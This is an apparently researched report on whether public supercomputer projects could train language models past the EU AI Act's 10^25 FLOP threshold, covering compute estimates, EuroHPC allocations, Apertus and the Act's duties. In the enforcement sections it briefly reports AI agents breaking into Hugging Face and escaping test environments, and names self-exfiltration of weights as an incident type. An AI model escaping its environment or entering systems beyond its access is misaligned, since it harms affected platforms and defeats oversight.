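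The TOP500 benchmark measures the efficiency of several public machines, but on a different task from training. TechRadar calculates that Lux reached about 70% of its 64-bit peak, Frontier 66% and El Capitan 64%. The benchmark solves one very large system of equations, mostly through large matrix multiplications, which suit the chips very well. Training a language model also relies on matrix multiplications but moves more data between them, so these percentages are better treated as a rough ceiling on training efficiency than as a forecast.

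EuroHPC JU asks Gigafactory bidders to aim for more than 85% GPU utilisation during training. This probably means the share of time the chips are busy, since 85% of peak speed would be extraordinary and EuroHPC JU treats low values as a sign of delays in loading data or in the network. A chip can be busy all day while performing far fewer operations than its peak would allow. A developer who put 85% into the formula for a run that achieved 40% of peak would calculate more than twice the real total.

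Estimates can also go wrong because training programs often save memory by discarding some intermediate results and recalculating them when needed. The chips then perform up to a third more operations, but the Commission does not require developers to count the repeated ones. A developer whose chips ran at 40% of peak, including the repeated operations, might have to count only 30% of peak.

A developer who relies on a typical utilisation from the literature risks exceeding the permitted 30% error. An assumed value of 40%, for example, stays within that limit only if the true value is between 28% and 52%. During the run, however, the developer can calculate the actual utilisation from the number of tokens processed per second, which the training software can measure.

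### Failures, restarts and partial use

Large runs stop often because a single faulty chip can halt thousands of others. The training program regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's current state, so that a failure doesn't erase all progress. After a failure, technicians or automatic software replace the faulty part, and the run resumes from the last checkpoint, repeating any work done after it was saved.

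The share of time lost to failures grows with the size of the cluster. Suppose, for illustration, that each chip fails once in 50,000 hours, or nearly six years, and that each failure wastes five minutes on repeated work and restarting. A cluster of 100,000 chips would have a failure every half hour and lose a sixth of its time, so it would take 3.5 days to reach 10^25 FLOP instead of 2.9. JUPITER would have a failure about every two hours and lose 4% of its time, which would add five days to its 122-day run to 10^26 FLOP. If each restart took half an hour, the larger cluster would make no progress.

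Public machines are also usually shared. A project using a quarter of JUPITER's chips would need 49 days to reach 10^25 FLOP and 16 months to reach 10^26. A project with half the chips, 30% utilisation and 4% of its time lost to failures would need about five weeks to reach 10^25 and about 11 months to reach 10^26.

Lux has about 504 nodes, or servers, with eight GPUs each. Running day and night, they would provide 4.4 million node-hours a year, of which 3.5 million, or roughly 80%, are available to users. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, those 3.5 million node-hours would amount to about 10^26 FLOP. The Genesis Mission's half would be about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to train five models at the 10^25 systemic-risk threshold if all of that time went to training them.

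Public users of a Gigafactory would share the machine with commercial customers. EuroHPC JU wants operators to give exceptionally heavy training runs a single block of computing power, but only on a best-efforts basis. If a Lot 2 consortium split its machine between sites, a run confined to the 75,000 H100-equivalents at the main site would take a day longer to reach 10^25 FLOP than one using the whole machine.

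### Estimating compute from the model

The Commission's other method starts from the model's architecture. A developer can multiply the number of training passes by the number of operations in each pass. For a large dense language model, one that uses all its parameters for every token, this comes to approximately:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working backwards from the error to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

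A dense model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would therefore need:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

Training the model takes about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 but well below 10^26. At 40% utilisation, JUPITER could train it in about 44 days, a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents in 10 or 11 days, and Solstice with Blackwell chips in just over four days.

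By the same formula, a dense model trained on 15 trillion tokens reaches 10^25 FLOP at about 111 billion parameters and 10^26 at about 1.1 trillion. A smaller model could reach the same totals with more training data. The 400-billion-parameter model would cross 10^25 after about 4.2 trillion tokens, less than a third of the way through its run.

The approximation leaves out some of the computation that a model does to relate tokens to one another. The omitted part is usually small, but it grows with the length of the text that the model processes at once. Counting the operations directly is therefore more accurate for training on very long documents.

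Developers can check the result of one formula against the other. If JUPITER took 60 days to train the 400-billion-parameter model, its chips could have performed about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP at full speed in that time. Training it required 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, so utilisation must have averaged about 29%. An implausible result, such as 90%, would mean the developer had the wrong chip speed, number of tokens or length of run.

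Many recent language models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which a router selects a few of many smaller networks, called experts, to process each token. The number of operations therefore depends only on the active parameters, those the model uses for a given token. The Commission offers the 6 × P × D approximation only for dense models, but its general rule of counting the operations in each pass also covers mixture-of-experts models. Developers can still get a good estimate from the approximation by using the number of active parameters for P.

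The difference can determine whether a model exceeds the systemic-risk threshold. If the 400-billion-parameter model used only 40 billion parameters per token, training it on the same 15 trillion tokens would take about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. A model with a trillion parameters, of which 50 billion were active, would take about 4.5 × 10^24, less than half the threshold. JUPITER could train the larger model in five or six days at 40% utilisation, though mixture-of-experts runs often achieve lower utilisation than dense ones because the chips must send tokens back and forth between experts.

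## Would any public project be given enough machine time?

At least one public project has already received enough machine time, in theory, to reach 10^25 FLOP, which takes about 7 million H100 GPU-hours at 40% utilisation. The Swiss Apertus project, which builds open language models, had 9 million GPU-hours on the Alps supercomputer for its 2026 release. But its main training runs used only about 2 million, and its largest model stayed below the systemic-risk threshold. The EU's biggest competition for machine time offers an allocation similar to Apertus's. Both are far below the 70 million hours needed for 10^26 FLOP.

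The thresholds apply only to total training compute, so a project doesn't need a whole machine. About 800 H100s running for a year would reach 10^25 FLOP, as would 3.3% of JUPITER's annual capacity.

### EuroHPC's access routes

EuroHPC JU controls only part of the time on its supercomputers, from 35% on the smaller petascale machines to 50% on the larger pre-exascale ones, according to its *Access to EuroHPC Systems*. The hosting countries use the rest. Up to 30% of EuroHPC JU's share can go to industrial AI projects, according to slides from the ADR Association (2025). On a machine where EuroHPC JU has half the time, that is at most 15% of the total.

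Small AI companies get this time free. Beginners can use Playground for quick tests, and more experienced users can apply for medium-sized allocations through Fast Lane. The third route, Large Scale, gives projects that need more than 50,000 GPU-hours access for up to a year, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Calls*. Running H100s for 50,000 GPU-hours yields about 7 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below even the Commission's 10^23 FLOP test for a general-purpose model.

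The upper limit is much higher. Granted AI, a directory of funding opportunities, reproduces terms that let one proposal request up to 4,644,864 GPU-hours on MareNostrum 5, a supercomputer in Barcelona with H100 chips. That is enough for about 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The terms describe this as a 12-month project, but only 339,000 GPU-hours are available each month, so using the full amount would take almost 14 months. In a year, a project could use about 4.1 million GPU-hours, enough for 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Reaching 10^25 in that time would take nearly 70% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, which is unrealistic. Training in 8-bit arithmetic might just reach it.

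Universities, companies and public bodies can also apply for Extreme Scale Access, which covers JUPITER, MareNostrum 5, Leonardo in Italy and LUMI in Finland. LUMI's *EuroHPC JU Extreme Scale call* requires applicants to justify "extremely large allocations". If EuroHPC JU controls half of JUPITER's time, a 10^25 FLOP training run would use about 7% of EuroHPC JU's annual share. That would be a very large grant for one project, but it is possible.

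However, a decision can take up to six months after the deadline, and awards last 12 months, according to IT4Innovations' *How to access European supercomputers in 2026*. A team that applied by the 19 October 2026 deadline might not hear back until April 2027.

Past awards were smaller. In the earlier Large AI Grand Challenge, four start-ups shared 8 million GPU-hours on LUMI and Leonardo (CORDIS, *Winners of prominent AI open innovation competition announced*). The chips in those machines have well under half the H100's peak speed, so an equal share of 2 million hours would have given each company only about 10^24 FLOP.

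### The Frontier AI Grand Challenge

In February 2026 the Commission opened a competition to select a single project to train a model with a capacity equivalent to at least 400 billion parameters. The winner can receive up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's total computing capacity for one year, according to EuroHPC JU (2026).

Whether 2.5% is enough for 10^25 FLOP depends on what "overall" means. JUPITER, LUMI, Leonardo and MareNostrum 5 together equal roughly 38,000 H100s by peak speed. Using 2.5% of that capacity for a year would provide about 8.3 million H100-hours, or 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation. If the percentage applies only to the time that EuroHPC JU controls, the prize is about half as large and well below the threshold. New machines would increase the prize.

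| Award | Machine time | Approximate FLOP at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Large AI Grand Challenge, equal share per start-up | 2 million GPU-hours on older chips | 10^24 |
| Large Scale access on MareNostrum 5, usable in a year | 4.1 million GPU-hours | 5.8 × 10^24 |
| Frontier AI Grand Challenge | 4 to 8 million H100-hours | 6 × 10^24 to 1.2 × 10^25 |
| Apertus 1.5, whole project | 9 million GPU-hours | 1.3 × 10^25 |

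The winner is EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, according to the European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026). The consortium plans to build an open-source model that covers all 24 official EU languages.

EUROPA could build a model of the required size without crossing 10^25 FLOP by using a mixture-of-experts design, which EuroHPC JU encourages and which takes less computation than a dense one. Training a dense 400-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens would take 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 25 million H100-hours, three times the most generous reading of the prize. For a mixture-of-experts model with 40 billion active parameters, training on the same data would take about 2.5 million H100-hours, and the model would stay below the threshold until it had processed about 42 trillion tokens. With 100 billion active parameters, it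 would cross the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens.

The consortium could also add computing power of its own, so a prize below the threshold does not guarantee a model below it.

### Time on American machines

American researchers compete for time on Frontier and Aurora mainly through two Department of Energy programmes. INCITE is open to ambitious computational projects in any field, while ALCC favours work related to the department's own mission. Both award time in node-hours. A Frontier node has four GPUs, so 10^25 FLOP would take about 4.5 million node-hours at 40% utilisation. That is just over 5% of Frontier's node-hours for a year, and the same computation would take less than 2% of Aurora's.

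INCITE distributes roughly 60% of the time on these machines among dozens of projects. A 10^25 FLOP training run would use about 9% of INCITE's time on Frontier. Reviewers would have to prefer one language model to several large projects in physics, chemistry or climate science.

The department can also give time directly to its own programmes. The Genesis Mission's half of Lux could provide about 5 × 10^25 FLOP a year, but the mission has 297 projects in its first year. An equal split would give each less than 2 × 10^23 from that machine. To train a model above 10^25, the department's leaders would have to concentrate the time on a few projects.

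### Apertus and other documented runs

Apertus appears to be the largest fully documented training run on a public machine. ETH Zurich, EPFL (the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne) and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre lead the project and released the first models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, in September 2025. Their technical report, *Apertus* (2025), gives the larger model's training data as 15 trillion tokens and its training compute as 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP, about two thirds of the systemic-risk threshold. The approximation 6 × parameters × tokens gives 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the reported total is plausible.

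The main run used around 6 million GPU-hours, which implies utilisation of about 32%. That leaves out failures, downtime and slow early periods. The team estimated that a repeat would take about 90 days on 4,096 GPUs once everything was set up, or 8.8 million GPU-hours including overheads. At that rate, the model would have reached 10^25 FLOP after about 133 days and 13 million GPU-hours, nearly double the 7 million estimate.

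The second release brought the project closer to the threshold. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes further training of both models on text, images and audio. The 70-billion-parameter model processed another 2 trillion tokens, plus about 0.2 trillion to prepare it for longer documents. Multiplying the reported operations per token by the number of tokens gives about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. The new model builds on the old one's weights, so its total includes the earlier training and comes to about 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

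| Training | Machine | Data | GPU-hours | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.0, 70 billion parameters | Alps | 15 trillion tokens | about 6 million | 6.74 × 10^24 |
| Apertus 1.5, further training of the 70-billion model | Alps | 2.2 trillion tokens | 1.8 million | about 1.1 × 10^24 |
| Apertus 1.5, further training of the 8-billion model | Alps | 4.2 trillion tokens | 270,000 | about 2.5 × 10^23 |
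| Brain-imaging models | JUPITER | Microscope images | 316,000 | 9.4 × 10^22 |

The total of 7.8 × 10^24 leaves out post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions and reason through problems. Post-training would have to add more than a quarter to bring the model over 10^25. In the models that Heim and Koessler examined in 2024, fine-tuning usually added about 1%, although some developers now use much more compute for it. Apertus 1.5 is therefore probably below the threshold.

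A shortage of machine time did not keep the project below the threshold. Reaching it would have taken another 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, or perhaps 2 to 3.5 million GPU-hours at the efficiency of the earlier runs. The project had about 7 million GPU-hours beyond those logged in the main runs, though these also had to cover experiments, evaluation and post-training, so they could not all have gone to a single training run.

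Sharing the machine also slowed the work. The Apertus team's reservation grew from about 150 to 600 nodes, each with four GPUs. Midway through, another user needed all of Alps for about two weeks, so the team could train only at night and at weekends. The interruption shows that a public centre will sometimes give one project the whole machine.

Xu and colleagues report utilisation of 20–33% for the main stages of the 70-billion-parameter model, measured while the software was running well. Start-ups, checkpoint saving and stalls reduced the effective speed by about another 30%. Those stages took 1.5 million GPU-hours for about 9 × 10^23 FLOP, so 10^25 FLOP would have taken around 16 million GPU-hours. The 7 million estimate is better read as the GPU-hours needed for an efficient run.

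Most research on public machines is far smaller. The brain-imaging work on JUPITER, described in *Samples, Sources, Space* (2026), used at most 256 chips at a time for each model. Pre-training all the models took less than a hundredth of 10^25 FLOP in total, and none of them was general-purpose.

In 2023, Oak Ridge researchers ran short performance tests of training software for a trillion-parameter model on Frontier, but they did not carry out a complete training run.

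### What public money buys at a Gigafactory

The Gigafactories could offer far more time, but public users will have to share it with commercial customers. The EU caps its spending at 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, but this does not entitle public users to 17% of the machine.

With equal national funding, total public spending could reach 34% of the equipment cost, but the price of an hour of machine time also has to cover electricity, buildings, staff and profit. The public share of machine time depends on the price each consortium offers.

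In a phase 1 Lot 2 project, the public share of machine time would depend heavily on the price. The EU and the states would spend up to €400 million over five years, or €80 million a year. At an illustrative price of €2 per H100-equivalent hour, that would buy 40 million hours a year, about 11% of what 40,000 H100-equivalents can deliver. At €1 the share would be 23%, and at €4 it would be 6%. The EU's maximum payment would not rise if the consortium built a larger machine, so the public share would shrink.

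Not all of those hours would be suitable for training. EuroHPC JU divides the services into three layers:

- Layer 1 gives expert teams direct access to the hardware.
- Layer 2 adds managed software for developing and training models.
- Layer 3 provides finished AI services, such as hosted models for public administrations and small firms.

In the first contract for a Lot 2 project, about 60% of the public time is for the first two layers and 40% for the third. The split for Lot 1 is even. In the €2 example, public users of a Lot 2 project would have about 24 million hours a year for developing models. That would realistically allow two runs at 10^25 FLOP, rather than the three it appears to allow, because EuroHPC JU's definition of an H100-equivalent overstates the performance of newer chips in 16-bit training. Several governments and the EU would have to agree to concentrate that time on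 so few projects.

A developer would also need many chips at once. A third of a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would reach 10^25 FLOP in about nine days and 10^26 in about three months. But operators only have to make their best efforts to provide an undivided block of that size, and must agree the arrangements with the public buyers. So a research team cannot count on getting a third of the machine on a particular date, even if it has been allocated enough machine time.

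Governments could buy more machine time. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform lists 18 member states that have signed the joint purchasing agreement, and countries without a Gigafactory can buy time from one elsewhere. However, any national spending on a project beyond the EU's contribution must comply with EU rules on subsidies to companies.

### People, data and money

A large allocation is of little use without a team that can keep thousands of chips working together. About 130 people are credited on Apertus 1.5. At one point, training on 256 nodes ran at about a tenth of its normal speed after restarting from a checkpoint. The computing centre's engineers traced the fault to a limit in the network software. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes the wider effort to adapt a scientific supercomputer to months of continuous training.

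A private company had to lead each consortium in the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, and applicants needed a record of developing models with more than 100 billion parameters, according to Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches "Frontier AI grand challenge"*. Few university groups could meet the second condition; even the largest Apertus model has only 70 billion parameters.

Data could become a limit too. If each token took as much compute as in the first Apertus run, a dense 70-billion-parameter model would need about 22 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP. Apertus uses only openly available data and leaves out websites whose owners object to AI training, so finding enough good text is harder than it is for a less restrictive developer. Its team also had to pause image collection when repeated requests to suspicious websites got one of the computing centre's shared internet addresses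 blocked. But the 70-billion-parameter Apertus model stopped training before using all its prepared multimodal data, so a shortage of data did not end that run.

Free machine time removes a project's largest expense but leaves others, such as paying researchers and engineers for years when the training run itself may last only a few months. OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of European universities, companies and computing centres that began work in 2025, has a budget of about €37 million and relies on EuroHPC machines for its computing.

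### Commercial tenants

A company could cross the threshold on a publicly supported machine before a public project does. Gigafactory consortia may rent large amounts of capacity to cloud providers, including global ones, which can run their own services on it. A tenant with 10,000 H100-equivalents would need about a month to reach 10^25 FLOP and would not have to win machine time in a public competition. AMD could reach the same total in about two months on its half of Lux.

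The main reason to doubt that a public project would be given enough machine time is the reported lack of demand for renting computing power to train models. The largest AI developers already have other suppliers. EUROPA could get enough time sooner than a project that has to wait for a Gigafactory to open, because it already has an award.

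## What must happen when a model crosses 10^25 FLOP in the EU?

The provider must notify the European Commission, usually before the main training run starts. Once the model passes the threshold, the provider must also evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. The provider may argue that the model is not advanced enough to need these measures, but the duties apply while the Commission considers this. The steps are the same for public developers and companies, whichever partner in a joint project is the provider.

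Some of these steps come from the AI Act and others from the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025. Only the Act is binding, and the Court of Justice of the European Union has final authority to interpret it. But according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a provider that departs from them risks a dispute with the regulator.

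### The estimate before training

The European Commission expects developers to estimate a model's training compute before the large pre-training run, though smaller experimental runs can come first. The estimate should be easiest for public projects, because they have to state in their applications how many GPU-hours they need. The computing centre's usage records may later help check the estimate.

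A provider whose estimate is below 10^25 FLOP must keep monitoring its actual and expected compute. The Commission treats everything the provider does to a model after pre-training begins, including updates after release, as work on the same model. A project could therefore cross 10^25 FLOP years after publishing its first version. The largest Apertus model used about 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP before post-training and could cross the threshold if the Swiss team keeps building on the same weights.

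The Commission allows an error of 30% in compute estimates, so a model reported just below the threshold may have crossed it. For example, a provider that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP may have used up to 1.04 × 10^25. A provider whose estimate is above about 7.7 × 10^24 should therefore record its assumptions and update the figure during the run.

### Two weeks to notify

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the provider to notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the threshold or "it becomes known that it will be met". If the first estimate is already above 10^25 FLOP, the two weeks start from that estimate.

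The notice period's early start matters on a fast machine. At 40% utilisation, JUPITER would need about 24 days to train a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP and would pass the threshold after about 12. If the two weeks started only then, the provider could finish training before it had to tell anyone.

It is less clear when a public project "knows" that it will cross the threshold. A team may apply for enough machine time to cross it and then receive half, or nothing. The date of the award seems the most sensible starting point, provided the team has settled the model's design. EUROPA, for example, has its award but could still choose a design that stays below 10^25 FLOP.

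The notification must give the estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and explain how the provider calculated it. The provider does not need the Commission's permission to train, and Article 52 imposes no waiting period.

### When the duties begin

Article 51 classifies a model as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The classification takes effect as soon as the model meets the condition, without a decision from the European Commission. In the JUPITER example, that would be on day 12, halfway through training.

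Lawyers disagree about how much the Act requires before release. Its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, some legal experts conclude that the Act does not cover models still in testing. A Commission official replied that the Commission would apply the rules during testing only if the model got out of its test environment and affected the EU market. The official gave the example of OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026.

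That reply is hard to reconcile with guidelines that call for notification before training and risk management from the start of pre-training. A provider could satisfy both by notifying early and doing its safety work during development. A university that trained a large model only for internal research might never have these duties, but if it later decided to publish the model, it would have to catch up on a lot of safety work.

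### The four duties in Article 55

Providers of systemic-risk models have four duties on top of the documentation and copyright rules for all general-purpose models:

- **Evaluation:** they test the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it behave dangerously.
- **Risk mitigation:** they assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, release or use.
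- **Incident reporting:** they track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.
- **Cybersecurity:** they protect both the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on.

The first two are worded broadly in the text reproduced in *EU AI Act*, and the Commission has had to specify what "systemic risk" covers. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the large-scale harms the Commission has in mind: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. A public model intended for translation or government services would still have to be assessed for these risks, since its general abilities could be useful for other purposes.

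The AI Office counts major security breaches as serious incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights or a model copying its own weights to another computer. A provider using a shared supercomputer would need the hosting entity's cooperation to meet the security duty, because the provider controls its own accounts and files but not the building or the network.

These duties last for the model's whole lifecycle, even if it is released under an open licence. A systemic-risk model also does not qualify for the exemption from some documentation duties that applies to other open-source models.

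### What the Code of Practice adds

Article 55 does not specify how much testing is enough or how quickly a provider must report an incident. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, is more specific. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is for providers of systemic-risk models.

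Under that chapter, a provider writes a safety and security framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission. The framework sets out how the provider will measure each risk, what level it considers acceptable and what it will do if the model exceeds it. By the time it releases the model, the provider also gives the AI Office a report with its test results and its reasons for considering the release safe. In most cases, independent outside evaluators must test the model too.

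The deadline for a first incident report depends on the harm:

| Serious incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

A research group might struggle to meet a two-day deadline if nobody monitors the model at weekends. However, the chapter waives its separate security commitment for a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download. A public model well behind the best open models might therefore be exempt from that commitment, although the cybersecurity duty in the Act itself would still apply.

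Signing the code of practice is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed it, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Meta refused, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The European Commission will mainly check whether signatories keep their commitments. It expects other providers to explain how their own measures meet the law, for instance by comparing them with the code, and warns that they may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. It may reduce fines for providers that have carried out the code's commitments.

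A public consortium without a compliance department would probably find it easier to follow the Code than to design its own system. It can sign up to the safety chapter before any of its models crosses the threshold. The Commission encourages informal contact during training and promises "particular consideration" to providers releasing their first systemic-risk model. The Commission acknowledges that outside evaluators are still developing their methods, but providers must still fulfil their duties.

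### Arguing that the model is not advanced enough

A provider whose model crosses the threshold can contest the classification by submitting arguments with its notification. The provider must supply the evidence, and under the law these challenges succeed only in exceptional cases. The Commission will look for arguments "manifestly calling into question" the presumption that the model has high-impact capabilities.

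The most promising approach is to show that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The European Commission asks for benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training is not complete. Developers can forecast results by training smaller models and projecting how performance will improve with more compute. The Commission also strongly advises providers to describe the model's architecture, size, training data and methods, the tools it will use and how much text it can process at once. In deciding, it will consider how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold.

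A provider could instead accept that its model has high-impact capabilities but argue that the model poses no systemic risk. Safeguards such as filtering dangerous requests or restricting access do not help this argument, because the Commission reasons that the underlying risk still exists and needs continuous management. The provider still has its Article 55 duties, but can count those safeguards towards them.

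The procedure runs as follows:

1. The provider submits its arguments with the notification and continues to meet its duties.
2. The Commission assesses the arguments. If it intends to reject them, it sends a draft decision, and the provider can respond and see the file.
3. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the model remains in the systemic-risk class.
4. If the Commission accepts them, the extra duties end when it informs the provider.

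Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's decision. After an acceptance, the provider must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially or if it learns that its information was wrong or incomplete, and the Commission can then reverse its decision.

### A public model of 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 2028

Suppose a public consortium trains a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 2028. The total is twice the threshold but tiny compared with the largest commercial runs:

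| Model | Training compute | The public model's compute as a share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 95% |
| Llama 3 405B, 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 53% |
| Grok 4, 2025 | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 4% |
| Leading model of mid-2028, if compute grew fivefold a year | about 6 × 10^28 FLOP | 0.03% |

The figure for Llama 3 405B, an open model from Meta, is an estimate by the Austrian regulator RTR, reported in the German article *Neu*. The last row extends Epoch AI's long-run trend, which companies may no longer be following. Even if they had stopped increasing training compute at Grok 4's level, the public model would have a twenty-fifth of the leading model's compute.

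The legal definition would also support the consortium's position. The European Commission ties systemic risk to the most advanced models "at any given point in time", or to others with an equivalent impact, and does not treat high-impact capabilities as a fixed level. The public model would probably outperform GPT-4 because training methods have improved, but that would not be enough to make it one of the most advanced models of 2028.

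Compute alone would not prove the case, however, because distillation from a stronger model or long reasoning during use could narrow the gap. The most useful evidence would be a large deficit on tests of abilities that worry regulators, such as finding software vulnerabilities or helping with biological weapons. A low average score on general benchmarks would be weaker evidence, because a model can be mediocre overall but very good at one dangerous task.

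The word "exceptionally" may be the biggest obstacle. By 2028, the providers of nearly every new model of this size could make the same argument, and the Commission might hesitate to grant exceptions routinely. It has not said how many models count as "the most advanced" or how far behind them a model must be to qualify.

With clear test results, the consortium would still have a good chance of success. But it has to notify the Commission before training, when it could offer only forecasts. It would also have to pay for evaluations and security while it waited, so its budget should assume that the duties will apply. If the Commission rejected its arguments, Article 52 gives no express right to a second review as frontier models advance. The right to request reassessment after six months covers only models that the Commission has designated using a separate list of criteria.

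### Designation below or above the threshold

The Commission can put a model in the systemic-risk class even if its training used less than 10^25 FLOP. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

The criteria, listed in Annex XIII of the Act, include the model's size, training data, compute, test results and number of users. Under the Annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A widely used public model could therefore attract the Commission's attention for its reach as well as its abilities. Even after accepting a provider's rebuttal, the Commission could later designate the model under these criteria.

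If the Commission designates a model under Annex XIII, the extra duties start when it informs the provider. The provider can request reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. If the Commission designates a model because its provider failed to notify, the duties apply from the date the model met the condition, and the provider may face a fine. The Commission must publish a list of systemic-risk models, subject to the protection of trade secrets, so a public model's classification would normally be published.

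### Whether the threshold or the rules have changed

The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months. They can extend this period by another three months.

The text of Article 51 on the AI Act Service Desk requires the Commission to use this power when necessary to keep the threshold in line with the state of the art. There is a strong case for raising the threshold because many models now exceed 10^25 FLOP. A threshold of 10^26 would free the consortium in the 2028 example from the presumption. But better algorithms let developers build more capable models with the same compute, which is a reason to be cautious about a large increase.

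The threshold and the two-week deadline have not changed since July 2025. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, did not change either article. It delayed duties for many high-risk AI systems, but Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that it did not delay those for general-purpose models. No delegated act on the threshold or revised edition of the guidelines seems to have appeared since.

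The Omnibus gave the AI Office sole supervision of certain AI systems built on general-purpose models, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). This mainly concerns providers that build a system on their own model, so a public consortium that released both a model and a chatbot based on it would usually deal with the AI Office for both.

### Enforcement since August 2026

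The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Apertus came out in September 2025, so it does not get that extension.

The Commission can now demand information, evaluate models itself, and require providers to reduce risks or withdraw a model. It can also fine providers for intentional or negligent breaches. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so the €15 million limit applies to any provider with a turnover below €500 million. That is about 40% of the budget of OpenEuroLLM, the European public consortium, although any fine must be proportionate. The provider has a right to respond before the Commission decides, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce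 or increase the fine.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler's date is probably more reliable because his firm represents providers in the EU. He adds that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55.

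Mondaq describes two groups of requests. One concerned security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. In October, Arab 48 reported that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, but it linked the replies to safety measures. The requests do not mean that the Commission has found a breach.

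Pressure grew after several companies' AI agents escaped their test environments. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission is also building secure environments to test advanced models itself (etailment, 2026, *EU-Kommission*). By 24 November, it had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

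As of early December 2026, the Commission seems not to have fined any general-purpose model provider or formally found one in breach, and no known case involves a public or academic developer. The Commission has not named all the recipients of its requests, so such a developer could be among them, but published accounts mention only companies.

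## Who is the provider when a model is trained on EuroHPC compute?

The provider is normally the organisation that releases the model under its own name. EuroHPC JU and the hosting entity do not become providers merely by granting machine time or running the machine. In a joint project, the European Commission would usually treat the coordinator as the provider. The least clear case is a university that gives its model away. It may have no duties, because the AI Act covers only models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity".

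### The wording of the definition

The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a provider as a person, public authority, agency or other body that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark.

The definition of a provider includes a body that has a model developed by someone else, and this part matters most to governments. In an example from the European Commission's guidelines, one organisation develops a model on behalf of another, and the client is the provider if it places the model on the market. A ministry could therefore be a provider even if none of its staff worked on the training.

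Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time. Later copying the published weights to its own servers does not make a company the model's provider. A website that hosts the files is not the provider either, because the Commission treats the developer who uploads them as the provider.

The definition of a provider does not mention the computer used for training. If a university trained a model on JUPITER and released it, neither EuroHPC JU nor the governments that paid for JUPITER would be the provider. A computing centre could become a provider by developing and releasing a model itself. The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, which helps lead Apertus, is closer to being a provider than a centre that only allocates computing time.

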